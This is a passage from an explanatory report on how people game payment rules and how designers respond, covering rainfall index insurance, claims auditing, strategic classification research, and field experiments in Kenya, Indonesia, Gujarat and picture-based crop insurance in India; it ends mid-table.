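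Payment rules are hard to keep secret, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and an insurance contract has to state what it pays. Most of this theory assumes that people know the rule perfectly. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) considers that far from reality. The assumption is fair for a written rainfall contract but less so for a welfare score built from dozens of questions.

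### What a stricter trigger costs honest people

The 80 mm trigger pays the right farmers only if those with 80 to 100 mm of rain tamper with their gauges. A farmer with 90 mm gets nothing without spending ₹500 to hide 10 mm. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to qualify. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden.

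The table shows this trade-off in the rainfall example, assuming deserving farmers' true rainfall is spread evenly between 0 and 100 mm.

| Trigger | Farmers who can get paid by tampering | Average burden on deserving farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm (ignores gaming) | up to 120 mm | ₹0 |
| 90 mm | up to 110 mm | ₹25 |
| 80 mm (most accurate) | up to 100 mm | ₹100 |

Milli and colleagues argue that an organisation should usually choose a middle course between ignoring gaming and guarding against it as fully as possible. One of their examples is aid after a natural disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their inputs, but an agency that ignores gaming will waste money it could have spent on them.

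The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose that guards watch the gauges in one village, so that hiding a millimetre of rain costs ₹100. Farmers there can afford to hide only 10 mm. With the trigger at 80 mm, those who had between 90 and 100 mm of rain go unpaid, although the designer meant to cover them. Farmers with that much rain who refuse on principle to tamper also go unpaid, however little tampering costs. Milli and colleagues proved that when one group faces higher costs than another, making the rule stricter never narrows the gap between their burdens and generally widens it.

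The gap can also widen when both groups face the same costs but one starts further below the cut-off. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a simple assumed cost of raising a score, a higher cut-off for loans increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the costs and the gaming are assumed, so the calculation shows which group would bear more of the burden of a stricter rule, but not how large that burden would be.

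### When a rule rewards real improvement

Some attempts to change an input are welcome, such as when a student studies for a higher test score instead of cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can make studying the better choice.

In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. The student has limited time and can study, which raises both scores, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, the student will cheat, because cheating adds 3 points to the test score and studying adds 2. If both scores count equally, the student will study, because an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying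 adds 3. Any weight on homework between one third and two thirds has the same effect.

But if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, the student can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, with 12 minutes to spare. No choice of weights can then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, a teacher can get students to put all their effort into studying exactly when no mix of other activities would produce scores at least as good in less time. They also proved that more complicated grading schemes don't help, because if any scheme in which a higher score never hurts can get students to study, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

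The teacher needs to know how much each activity raises each score, and the student needs to know the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies what happens when people don't fully understand the rule or don't know which of their inputs affect the others.

These results matter most for payments that reward performance, such as bonuses for schools or clinics. Insurance pays for losses, so the real changes that raise a payment, such as letting a crop fail, are usually unwelcome. The same reasoning still supports using several inputs, because a real drought lowers the rainfall record, the vegetation index and the harvest together, while a farmer faking a drought has to falsify each separately. This advantage disappears if a single act, such as bribing the official who compiles the data, changes them all.

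### Lump sums and gradual payments

An insurer can also make gaming less profitable by changing how the payment rises as rainfall drops below the trigger. For example, two rainfall contracts both have a trigger of 100 mm and a maximum payment of ₹1,000. The lump-sum contract pays ₹1,000 whenever recorded rainfall is below the trigger. The gradual contract pays ₹10 for each millimetre of recorded rainfall below the trigger. If 104 mm of rain falls, neither contract should pay anything. The table shows what a farmer would gain by hiding some of that rain.

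| Rain hidden | Record | Gain under the lump-sum contract | Gain under the gradual contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 99 mm | ₹1,000 | ₹10 |
| 24 mm | 80 mm | ₹1,000 | ₹200 |
| 54 mm | 50 mm | ₹1,000 | ₹500 |
| 104 mm (gauge blocked) | 0 mm | ₹1,000 | ₹1,000 |

The gradual contract removes nearly all the profit from small distortions but none of the profit from blocking the gauge completely. How well it protects against tampering therefore depends on what tampering costs. If each hidden millimetre costs ₹50, nobody will hide rain under the gradual contract, because a millimetre brings in only ₹10. But a lid costs the same whether it keeps out 5 mm of rain or 104 mm. If it costs ₹300, a farmer who can keep it on all season makes ₹700 under either contract, leaving aside the risk of detection.

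The gradual contract also gives farmers a reason to tamper in dry seasons. If only 60 mm falls, the lump-sum contract already pays in full, so a farmer gains nothing by blocking the gauge. The gradual contract pays ₹400, so blocking the gauge brings in another ₹600. The gradual contract therefore makes tampering more attractive to a farmer who has to decide before the season starts. If every total from 0 to 200 mm is equally likely, blocking the gauge adds ₹750 on average under the gradual contract and ₹500 under the lump-sum one.

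The gradual contract also pushes manipulators towards large distortions, which are easier to notice. A gauge that reads 99 mm instead of 104 mm looks normal, but a reading of zero looks wrong when neighbouring gauges recorded 100 mm. A gradual schedule therefore works best alongside a check for implausible readings, since it removes the profit from the small distortions that such a check would miss.

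### Paying less than the full claim

Some distortions cost more as they grow. A shopkeeper who exaggerates fire damage, for example, needs more forged receipts for a bigger claim. Economists call this setting costly state falsification. Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2021), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, trace it to a 1989 model by Lacker and Weinberg, which Crocker and Morgan (1998) adapted to insurance in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* Crocker and Tennyson apply a version of the model to liability claims in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*. In their version, the insurer sees only the size of the claim, and the claimant can spend resources to inflate it.

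Models of this kind favour payments that rise by less than one rupee for each extra rupee claimed. For a simple example, let s be the share of each claimed rupee that the insurer pays. Suppose that having no insurance is as bad for the policyholder as a certain loss of ₹300, and that under full cover (s = 1) the policyholder would spend ₹100 on inflating a claim. If both costs follow the usual squared form, their total is

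300(1 − s)² + 100s²

Full cover costs ₹100 and no cover costs ₹300. The total cost is lowest, at ₹75, when the insurer covers three-quarters of every loss (s = 0.75). Policyholders then waste less effort on exaggeration than under full cover, but someone who loses ₹2,000 has to bear ₹500 of it. If exaggerating were easier, so that people would spend ₹300 on it under full cover, the best share for the insurer to cover would fall to one half.

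This argument for a weaker response rests on wasted effort, whereas the one for underweighting manipulable data rested on differences in how much people gamed. Here everyone inflates their claim by the same amount, so the insurer can allow for it by lowering every payment, again at the expense of honest claimants, but the effort people put into exaggerating is still wasted.

### Checking claims

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract between two people, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can observe only by paying for a check. Without a check, the payment can't depend on the income the first person reports, because that person would always give the most profitable report. Since checks cost money, the best contract uses them, and adjusts the payment to actual income, only when income is low. Townsend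 used this to explain why insurance policies have deductibles, because a small loss isn't worth the cost of verifying it.

In the basic model, the contract fixes in advance which outcomes lead to an audit. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can do better, and Mookherjee and Png developed the theory of random audits in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). Suppose that a false claim brings in ₹1,000 and costs nothing to make, that an audit costs the insurer ₹100, and that anyone caught loses the payment and pays a fine of ₹3,000. As with the rain gauge, the penalty is three times the gain, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter false claims. Auditing then costs the insurer an average of ₹25 per claim, instead of the ₹100 it would cost to audit every claim. But if claimants are too poor to pay a fine of more than ₹500, the insurer has to audit 67% of claims.

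These calculations assume that the insurer keeps its promise to audit. If nobody cheats, each audit costs ₹100 and finds nothing, so the insurer is tempted to stop. Once it stops, cheating becomes profitable again. Without a binding commitment, an audit is worth its cost only if at least 10% of claims are false, because it then saves at least ₹100 on average. Fraud therefore tends to stay near that level instead of disappearing. Picard's survey *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025) discusses such limits on what insurers can credibly threaten. An enforced law or contract that fixes the audit rate would remove the problem.

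Claimants can also make checks more expensive. For example, a farmer who ploughs in a failed crop before the assessor arrives destroys most of the evidence. *Hardball and the soft touch*, a 1997 paper by Bond and Crocker, finds that the best contract in such cases pays more than the loss when the loss is easy to monitor, which gives claimants a reason to keep their losses easy to check.

### How much to audit

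Audits can also determine whether people game a rule or really improve. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an applicant who is just short of approval, which is worth 1. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate a stated income for 0.3, or inflate a statement of assets for 0.2. Being caught in a lie leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting away with it. If the chance of detection is 5%, inflating the assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant does it. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

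Much less auditing would have been enough. Lying about assets stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 20%, and lying about income at 15%. Beyond those rates, extra checks deter nobody and still lead to some false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that in their model welfare is highest when the organisation audits just enough to deter gaming, and falls if it audits more. When people differ in how much they would lose by being caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them from gaming. An organisation that still finds some fraud is therefore not necessarily auditing too little.

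Whether people cheat depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the stakes, so an organisation can deter the same fraud with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties. Someone concerned with everyone's welfare would choose frequent checks and mild penalties. This matters for poor claimants, because a severe penalty after a mistaken audit could harm them more than the loss they had insured against.

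Auditing also reduces the need to underweight data that people can manipulate. If checks make it unprofitable to lie about assets, the organisation can give declared assets more weight and so help honest people whose declarations show that they are in need. But the model assumes that the chance of detecting a faked input is the same however much someone changes it. That seems wrong for rain gauges, where a reading of zero attracts more attention than one that is 5 mm too low.

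### A satellite contract that farmers can ask to have audited

Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018) applied the idea of costly checks to index insurance in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*. They asked 323 rice farmers in north-eastern Tanzania about their harvests from 2003 to 2012, and used satellite measures of vegetation to predict the average yield in ten small zones. The predictions explained 42% of the variation in yields but understated the largest losses. Four times, a zone lost more than a quarter of its normal yield in a year, but the model never predicted a loss above 20%.

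Flatnes and colleagues' contract bases payments on the satellite prediction, but lets farmers request an audit when the payment falls too far short of their zone's real loss. Assessors would then measure yields by crop-cutting, as in a similar scheme piloted in Ethiopia. If the audit confirms the shortfall, the insurer pays the real loss and the cost of the audit. Otherwise, the farmers may have to pay for the audit. The researchers calculated that audits should be available only when the shortfall is at least 15% to 20% of normal yield, because smaller corrections aren't worth their cost.

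They then simulated 1,000 farmers in each zone and counted how many would be better off with each contract. Demand was 36% for the satellite contract with audits. For the satellite contract alone, the abstract gives 22%, but the results and conclusion give 27%. Demand for an area-yield contract was only 16%, because measuring the harvest every season is expensive. Audits also removed much of the basis risk. Errors in the satellite index eliminated 53% of the benefit farmers would get from an ideal area-yield contract, and audits costing 2% of the sum insured reduced that loss to 15%.

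These figures describe the quality of the cover. Nobody bought the contracts, and the study did not observe any gaming. The simulated farmers know their zone's average yield exactly, request an audit only when they are entitled to a correction, and cannot influence the result.

Real farmers might request audits more freely, because crop-cutting measures a few small plots and can give a low figure by chance. If an audit always revealed the truth, as Townsend assumed, an unjustified request would gain the farmer nothing and cost the fee. With a margin of 15%, a successful request brings in at least 15% of the sum insured, while a failed one costs 2%, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 12%. If an audit costs 10% of the sum insured, the chance has to be above 40%. An insurer could discourage speculative requests by charging more than the audit costs, but a high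 charge would also put off farmers with real losses who are unsure how their neighbours' fields have done.

The risk is greater if farmers can influence the audit, for example by steering assessors towards the worst plots. Under the two-trigger cotton policy in Mali, a false figure from one village could not trigger a payment on its own. The Tanzanian design pays if either the satellite or the audit shows a loss, so farmers would only have to distort the easier of the two, almost certainly the crop-cutting. The satellite input is hard to tamper with, but that doesn't protect the insurer if an audit can override it.

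Audits that only farmers can request also correct only underpayments. In the Tanzanian data, the satellite contract paid too much 15% of the time, and no farmer would request an audit in those cases. If the insurer could also audit some payments at random, it would catch some of these overpayments, but farmers could no longer be certain of being paid when the index triggers a payment.

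## Field experiments on gaming a rule and on paying the auditor

Three field experiments have tested parts of this theory. In Kenya, researchers paid people according to rules with different weights and showed the rules to only some of them. In Indonesia, researchers changed which assets a welfare census asked about. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors who measure factory pollution. All three experiments assigned these conditions at random, so differences in behaviour between the groups are good evidence of the conditions' effects.

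### Kenya: an app that paid people for how they used their phones

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps. Lenders predict who will repay by looking at how applicants use their phones, such as how often they call or text, which gives borrowers a reason to change those habits. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) mention a swindler who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

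To study this kind of gaming, researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app on their smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants each week instead and randomly varied what the payment depended on.

In some weeks the payment didn't depend on phone use, which showed how people normally behaved. In others the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last eight weeks, it paid according to rules that combined up to three behaviours to predict something about the user. A typical message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 US dollars) if the app predicted that the user was a high-income earner.

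### Estimating what it costs to change a habit

The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d costs a person cd²/2, where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone paid β per unit then does best by changing the behaviour by β/c. For example, if people send 29 more texts a week when paid one cent per text, c is 1/29, or about 0.034. The same assumption underlies the worked example on retraining, with gaming ability g in place of 1/c.

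| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted weekly change if each unit earns 1 US cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Most of these results are expected, since texts are cheap to send and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one. People hardly changed averages, such as the length of their typical call. The individual estimates are rough, however. In a simple regression, the estimated effect of one cent is 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.

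People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from things the researchers had not measured.

### How the costs enter the estimator

A standard model takes people's normal behaviour x and finds the weights that best predict the target y. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights that minimise the average of

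(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here y is the amount the person ought to receive, α is a fixed payment and β is the weight on the behaviour. With several behaviours, each has its own β and c. The term β/c is the change in behaviour that the weight will cause, so the calculation evaluates each possible weight on the data that weight would produce. If the assumptions about behaviour are right, the result is the performative optimum, which the organisation can reach without deploying a series of models.

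As in the worked example, a shift of the same size by everyone would do no damage, because a lower fixed payment could offset it. The estimator changes the weights because people differ in their ability to game the rule. It usually cuts the weights most where behaviour is easiest to change, because those differences distort the data most there.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much people differ in ways that nobody has measured, and the researchers set this quantity partly by judgement. Before they had any results from complete rules, they picked a value large enough to make the robust rule noticeably different from the standard one. After comparing the model's predictions with what people did, they kept that value in all but one of the later weeks.

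For income, the two rules paid the following amounts in US cents:

standard: 301 + 0.63 × calls made − 0.40 × texts sent + 0.07 × texts received

robust: 305 + 0.54 × calls made − 0.11 × texts sent − 0.12 × evening texts

Participants with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The robust rule puts 73% less weight on texts sent but only 13% less on calls, because calls are harder to change. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are a little harder to change.

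### Results when the rule was hidden and when it was disclosed

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each person a target for the app to predict, a standard or robust rule, and a hidden or disclosed version of that rule. The targets included income, intelligence-test scores, marital status, technical skills and several measures of phone activity. People with a hidden rule learned only the target and how much they could earn. People with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn them.

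The table shows the typical error in the payments (the square root of the average squared error) across all targets, in US dollars. Payments could range from 50 to 1,000 shillings, or about $0.50 to $10.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to normal behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower than the standard version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Squared error, the measure used in the worked example, was 21% lower. When the rule was hidden, the robust version's error was only 2% lower, which could easily be due to chance. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one would have raised error by 9.3%.

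Hiding the rule worked well because people mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour under hidden rules were in the direction that raised payment, compared with about 75% under disclosed rules. For example, people trying to get the app to classify them as high earners seem to have sent more texts, although each text reduced their payment.

The cost estimates predicted the robust rule's error under disclosure quite well, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. But they greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, at $7.78 against an actual $4.64. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the method succeeds by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and may not need precise estimates of how much gaming each rule would cause.

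An organisation might be able to use people's guesses, which are cheaper than experimental estimates. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses correlated only weakly with the experimental estimates (0.30). Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, weights based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental estimates did. For intelligence they achieved none, but very little improvement was possible.

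Björkegren and colleagues also simulated two common alternatives to the robust rule. Dropping the behaviours that are easiest to change discarded useful information and did worse than the robust rule. Retraining the standard model repeatedly did almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then its accuracy fell. When predicting intelligence, the model ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining.

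### How far the Kenyan results carry

The rewards for gaming were small. One disclosed rule paid 5 shillings for every ten calls, so a hundred extra calls in a week would have earned someone about 50 US cents. A borrower who can get a larger loan, and perhaps never repay it, has much more reason to learn what the lender is looking for. Each rule also lasted only a week, and the researchers never gave a hidden rule to anyone who had already seen the formula for the same target. This kept the comparison clean, but the experiment can't show how long a rule would stay secret among borrowers who talk to each other and apply repeatedly.

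The average gain of 11% may also be higher than an organisation should expect. The researchers chose targets partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare. One target was the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week, and texting was the easiest behaviour to change. For income alone, the errors under disclosure were $3.68 and $3.48, but each group had fewer than 100 observations, so the difference could be due to chance.

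Phone use predicted some of the targets poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores, so a rule for either would have reduced the typical error by little more than 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount, even if nobody gamed it. For these targets, robust weights could at best stop a weak rule from becoming harmful.

Other problems probably matter less. The study lost a week of data to a server failure, and some of the robust rules used in the field relied on preliminary cost estimates or contained a small error. The researchers calculated that the typical rule still delivered 90% of the improvement expected from the final version. Some people had also helped to supply the cost estimates used in their later rules. When the researchers excluded anyone they had previously paid for the same behaviours, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure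 was about 12%.

The findings have changed little between versions of the paper. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated the loss from moving to a disclosed robust rule at about 8%, compared with 9.3% in the later version. The August 2026 appendix, on the American Economic Association's website, has the same error figures as the 2025 text. "Robust" describes the results better than "proof", since disclosure still made the payments less accurate.

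### Indonesia: hiding a television or not buying one

The Kenyan app recorded what people did with their phones, so they could raise their payments only by behaving differently. Welfare offices, by contrast, often rely on what households declare. A family that wants to look poorer can then hide an asset such as a television, which makes the records wrong. It can also give up a phone or livestock, which could make it poorer.

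Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, separated the two in a national experiment. Every three or four years, the Indonesian government sends enumerators to poorer households to record their housing and possessions. It uses the answers to predict each household's income and offers benefits to those with low predictions, a method known as a proxy-means test. The government keeps the formula secret. But officials hold meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census will help decide who gets benefits, and households hear the enumerators' questions.

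The 2015 census covered 25 million households. The researchers worked with the government to vary two of its questions at random across the country's 34 provinces. Enumerators asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. Only a few officials knew that the government left all four answers out of its formula. The new questions therefore did not affect who received benefits, and any effect on households had to come from what people expected.

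About six months after the census, a separate national survey asked roughly 300,000 households about all four assets. About 11% reported a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share was 1.7 percentage points (16%) lower. Asking about the other three assets had no detectable effect. A year later, the difference in reported televisions had disappeared.

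Banerjee and colleagues checked whether people had really bought fewer televisions, using monthly sales figures from a market research firm that tracked retailers with 85% to 90% of the country's sales of large flat screens. Sales had not fallen in the provinces where the census asked about televisions. For ownership to fall by 16% in six months, sales would have had to drop by 62%, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 6%. The researchers concluded that at least 94% of the fall in reported ownership was misreporting. Phone companies' records also showed no fall in active SIM cards, although those estimates were less precise.

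Televisions may have been the asset most worth hiding. The researchers re-estimated the government's formula with the four new questions included, and found that denying that they owned a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other assets. Households couldn't have known these numbers, but they might well have guessed that a flat-screen television is a sign of wealth. A television is also easier to hide from a visitor than a toilet or a room. SIM cards are even easier to hide, but the average household had more than two, so owning one is weak evidence of wealth. The researchers describe this explanation as speculative.

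The evidence on purchases is stronger than the evidence on misreporting. Of the four assets studied, only televisions showed a fall in reporting, and only in one of the two survey years. After an adjustment for testing four assets, the fall is statistically significant only when the analysis also controls for earlier differences between districts. With 34 provinces, a few unusual ones could affect the result.

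The 16% comes from a later survey, so it also does not estimate how many owners lied to the census. That survey played no part in deciding benefits, although families may not have known or believed that. The researchers could not make the same comparison in the census because it asked about televisions in only some of the provinces. People might have lied more to the census, where they had more to gain, or less, if they did not think to hide the television until after the enumerator had visited.

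False answers can do harm even in a survey that is not used to decide payments, because governments use such surveys to calculate poverty rates and usually to estimate the formulas for proxy-means tests. If families keep underreporting televisions in the survey, the next formula will be based on distorted data even if nobody lies in the census again.

The benefits at stake were real, but the reward for giving up any one asset was small and uncertain. The test used 34 characteristics of a household and its home. If households had fully understood the formula, it would have discouraged spending about as much as a 15% tax, but they had no way to work that out. The sales figures also end 16 months after the census, well before the next one was due. A family might reasonably buy a television straight after one census and put off buying a second until after the next census. The experiment is therefore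 good evidence that adding a question under a secret formula doesn't stop people from buying things in the short run. It is weaker evidence about a published formula, or about an asset that would by itself disqualify a family from benefits.

### Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Kenyan app and the Indonesian enumerators collected data independently, but measurements are often made by people who gain from a particular answer. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator an annual audit of their emissions. For most of that time, each plant has hired and paid its own auditor, who may lose the customer by reporting high readings.

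Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. A false reading could help a plant avoid a penalty rather than collect a payout, but the incentive was similar. The stakes were high because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this type of audit. The researchers chose about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

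- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat ₹45,000 per plant (about $900) from a central fund, enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned ₹52,500 per audit, the next quarter ₹40,000 and the least accurate quarter ₹35,000.

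The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many were only just below it. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Plants paid about ₹24,000 on average for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about ₹40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

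Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time showed the same pattern, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than plants under the old one. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

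Auditors announced their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters or turn down its boiler for the day. Some low readings may therefore have been accurate when taken. Advance notice can't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why the same auditors reported higher pollution when somebody else paid them. Unannounced checks are still valuable, because even an honest auditor can record unusually low pollution when the plant knows the date of the visit.

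### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked

The experiment can't show which of the changes improved reporting, because the same plants received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will attract business even when someone repeats a few of the readings. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. A higher fee without checks gives the auditor more money for the same false report. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but they did not randomly assign that change separately.

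An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter earned ₹17,500 less per audit, a modest sum compared with what a plant could lose. A plant facing closure could have offered a bribe larger than that, though it would also have had to compensate the auditor for the risk of losing the licence to audit. Random assignment probably also made bribery harder to arrange, since neither side knew in advance whom they would be dealing with.

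Two years may be too short for plants to find ways round the system, such as learning which auditors would accept money or approaching the colleges that repeated the readings. But auditors knew that the scheme was temporary, which gave them less reason to protect their place in it. A permanent reform could therefore do better or worse. The emissions results cover only one survey after the audits ended, and each year between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit. The shares were similar in the two groups, so the missing audits are unlikely to explain the difference in reporting, but they leave the regulator without readings from many plants.

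### Comparing secrecy, robust weights and independent measurement

In Kenya, secrecy protected the payments better than robust weights did. The standard rule, when disclosed, had a typical error of $4.64. Hiding the rule reduced the error by $0.86, while changing the weights reduced it by $0.51. But the secret had to last only a week, among people with little reason to investigate it. The Indonesian government had kept its formula secret for years, and families still seem to have worked out that a television might count against them, because the enumerators had asked about televisions. Even the formula may not stay secret, since local officials in Colombia learned how the government calculated a poverty score. Insurers have to state their formula in the contract.

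Robust weights suit rules that people can see, but they need good data. The researchers in Kenya recorded their targets, such as income, before any reward depended on them. A welfare office that has been paying benefits for years might find it hard to get equally honest answers. Robust weights also need at least one useful input that is hard to change. They could have done little to help the regulator in Gujarat, where the readings were the only direct measure of pollution. If auditors report 7% of plants over the limit when 59% are, a regulator who gives the readings less weight is misled less often but still doesn't know which plants exceed it.

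The Gujarat experiment produced the largest improvement, over two years and with large sums at stake, but it also used the most expensive safeguard. An audit cost ₹45,000, almost twice the usual price, not counting the repeated readings. That is too much to spend on checking a Kenyan participant's weekly payment of $4 or the televisions in one Indonesian home. The cost is easier to justify when many payments depend on one measurement. If 500 farmers have policies that pay on the same village yield, an independent measurement at that price would cost ₹90 per policy. It could save much more than that, because a single false figure would lead the insurer to overpay all 500 farmers.

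## Trials of crop insurance that pays on farmers' own photographs

The regulator in Gujarat got more honest readings once factories stopped choosing and paying the people who took them. Picture-based crop insurance, by contrast, relies on evidence from the claimants themselves. Farmers photograph their own fields, and the insurer pays for the damage visible in the pictures. The main attraction is the low cost. *Picture-based crop insurance* (Ceballos, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) reports that assessing one farmer's photographs cost $5.35 in the first trial, half as much as a crop-cutting experiment. Photographs also tie the payment to the farmer's own plot, which reduces basis risk.

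### How photographs become a payment

Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) designed the scheme with the insurer HDFC Ergo for wheat farmers in the Indian states of Haryana and Punjab. To enrol, a farmer faced north and took a wide picture of the plot with a phone app that recorded the location. The farmer was then supposed to retake the picture from the same spot two or three times a week until harvest. A pole in the field marked the view, and the app laid a transparent copy of the first picture over the camera's image so that the farmer could line up distant trees and buildings.

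At the end of the season, three wheat experts separately reviewed each series of photographs. They estimated how much of the crop was lost and judged what had caused the loss and whether the farmer had managed the crop badly. The median estimate set the payment, but if the experts disagreed widely, they reviewed the photographs together. A loss of 20% to 50% paid ₹3,900, a loss of 50% to 75% paid ₹7,800, and a loss above 75% paid ₹13,000.

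Most of these steps make a particular kind of gaming harder.

| Step | Gaming that it makes harder |
|---|---|
| First picture before any damage | Picking the worst part of the field after a loss |
| Recorded location | Photographing somebody else's damaged field |
| Pole and transparent overlay | Turning the camera towards a bad patch |
| Repeated pictures all season | Showing only the worst moment, or blaming the weather for a neglected crop |
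| Wide views instead of close-ups | Passing off a few damaged plants as a damaged field |
| Experts who see only pictures and an ID number | Getting a friendly assessor to raise the figure |

The fixed view also creates a weakness, because the farmer knows exactly which part of the field counts. An average acre in the trial yielded about 20 quintals (2,000 kg) of wheat. Suppose wheat sells for ₹1,600 a quintal and the picture mainly shows a tenth of the acre. Ruining that tenth would cost the farmer about ₹3,200, but it could look like a total loss and bring in ₹13,000. This would be mostly gaming, since the rest of the field is unharmed. Only the experts' judgement about the cause of the damage guards against it.

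The payment also jumps at each step, as under the lump-sum rainfall contract. A farmer whose loss looks like 21% instead of 19% gains ₹3,900. Here, though, the farmer can't predict how three strangers will judge the photographs, so a small exaggeration may not raise the payment.

### The Indian trial

The trial took place in the winter season of 2016/17. The researchers chose 25 weather stations, two villages near each station and 15 farmers in each village, for a total of 750 farmers in 50 villages. (*The Role of Asymmetric Information in Multi-Peril Picture-Based Crop Insurance* (Ceballos and Kramer, 2021), a later paper on the trial, gives the number of villages as 100 in its introduction, but its description of the sampling gives 50.) All the farmers were offered free insurance for one acre against heavy rain and heat, on condition that they sent in photographs. In half of the villages,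 chosen at random, the insurance also covered damage visible in the photographs.

Since farmers in both groups took photographs, the experts could assess everyone's fields without knowing who had picture cover. If the cover led farmers to neglect their crops or stage damage, fields in the villages that had it should have looked worse. The researchers also asked farmers what inputs they had used and, with only a day's notice, sent teams to cut and weigh wheat samples just before harvest.

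The table shows the main results. The last column gives the approximate 95% range implied by the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Difference with picture cover | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
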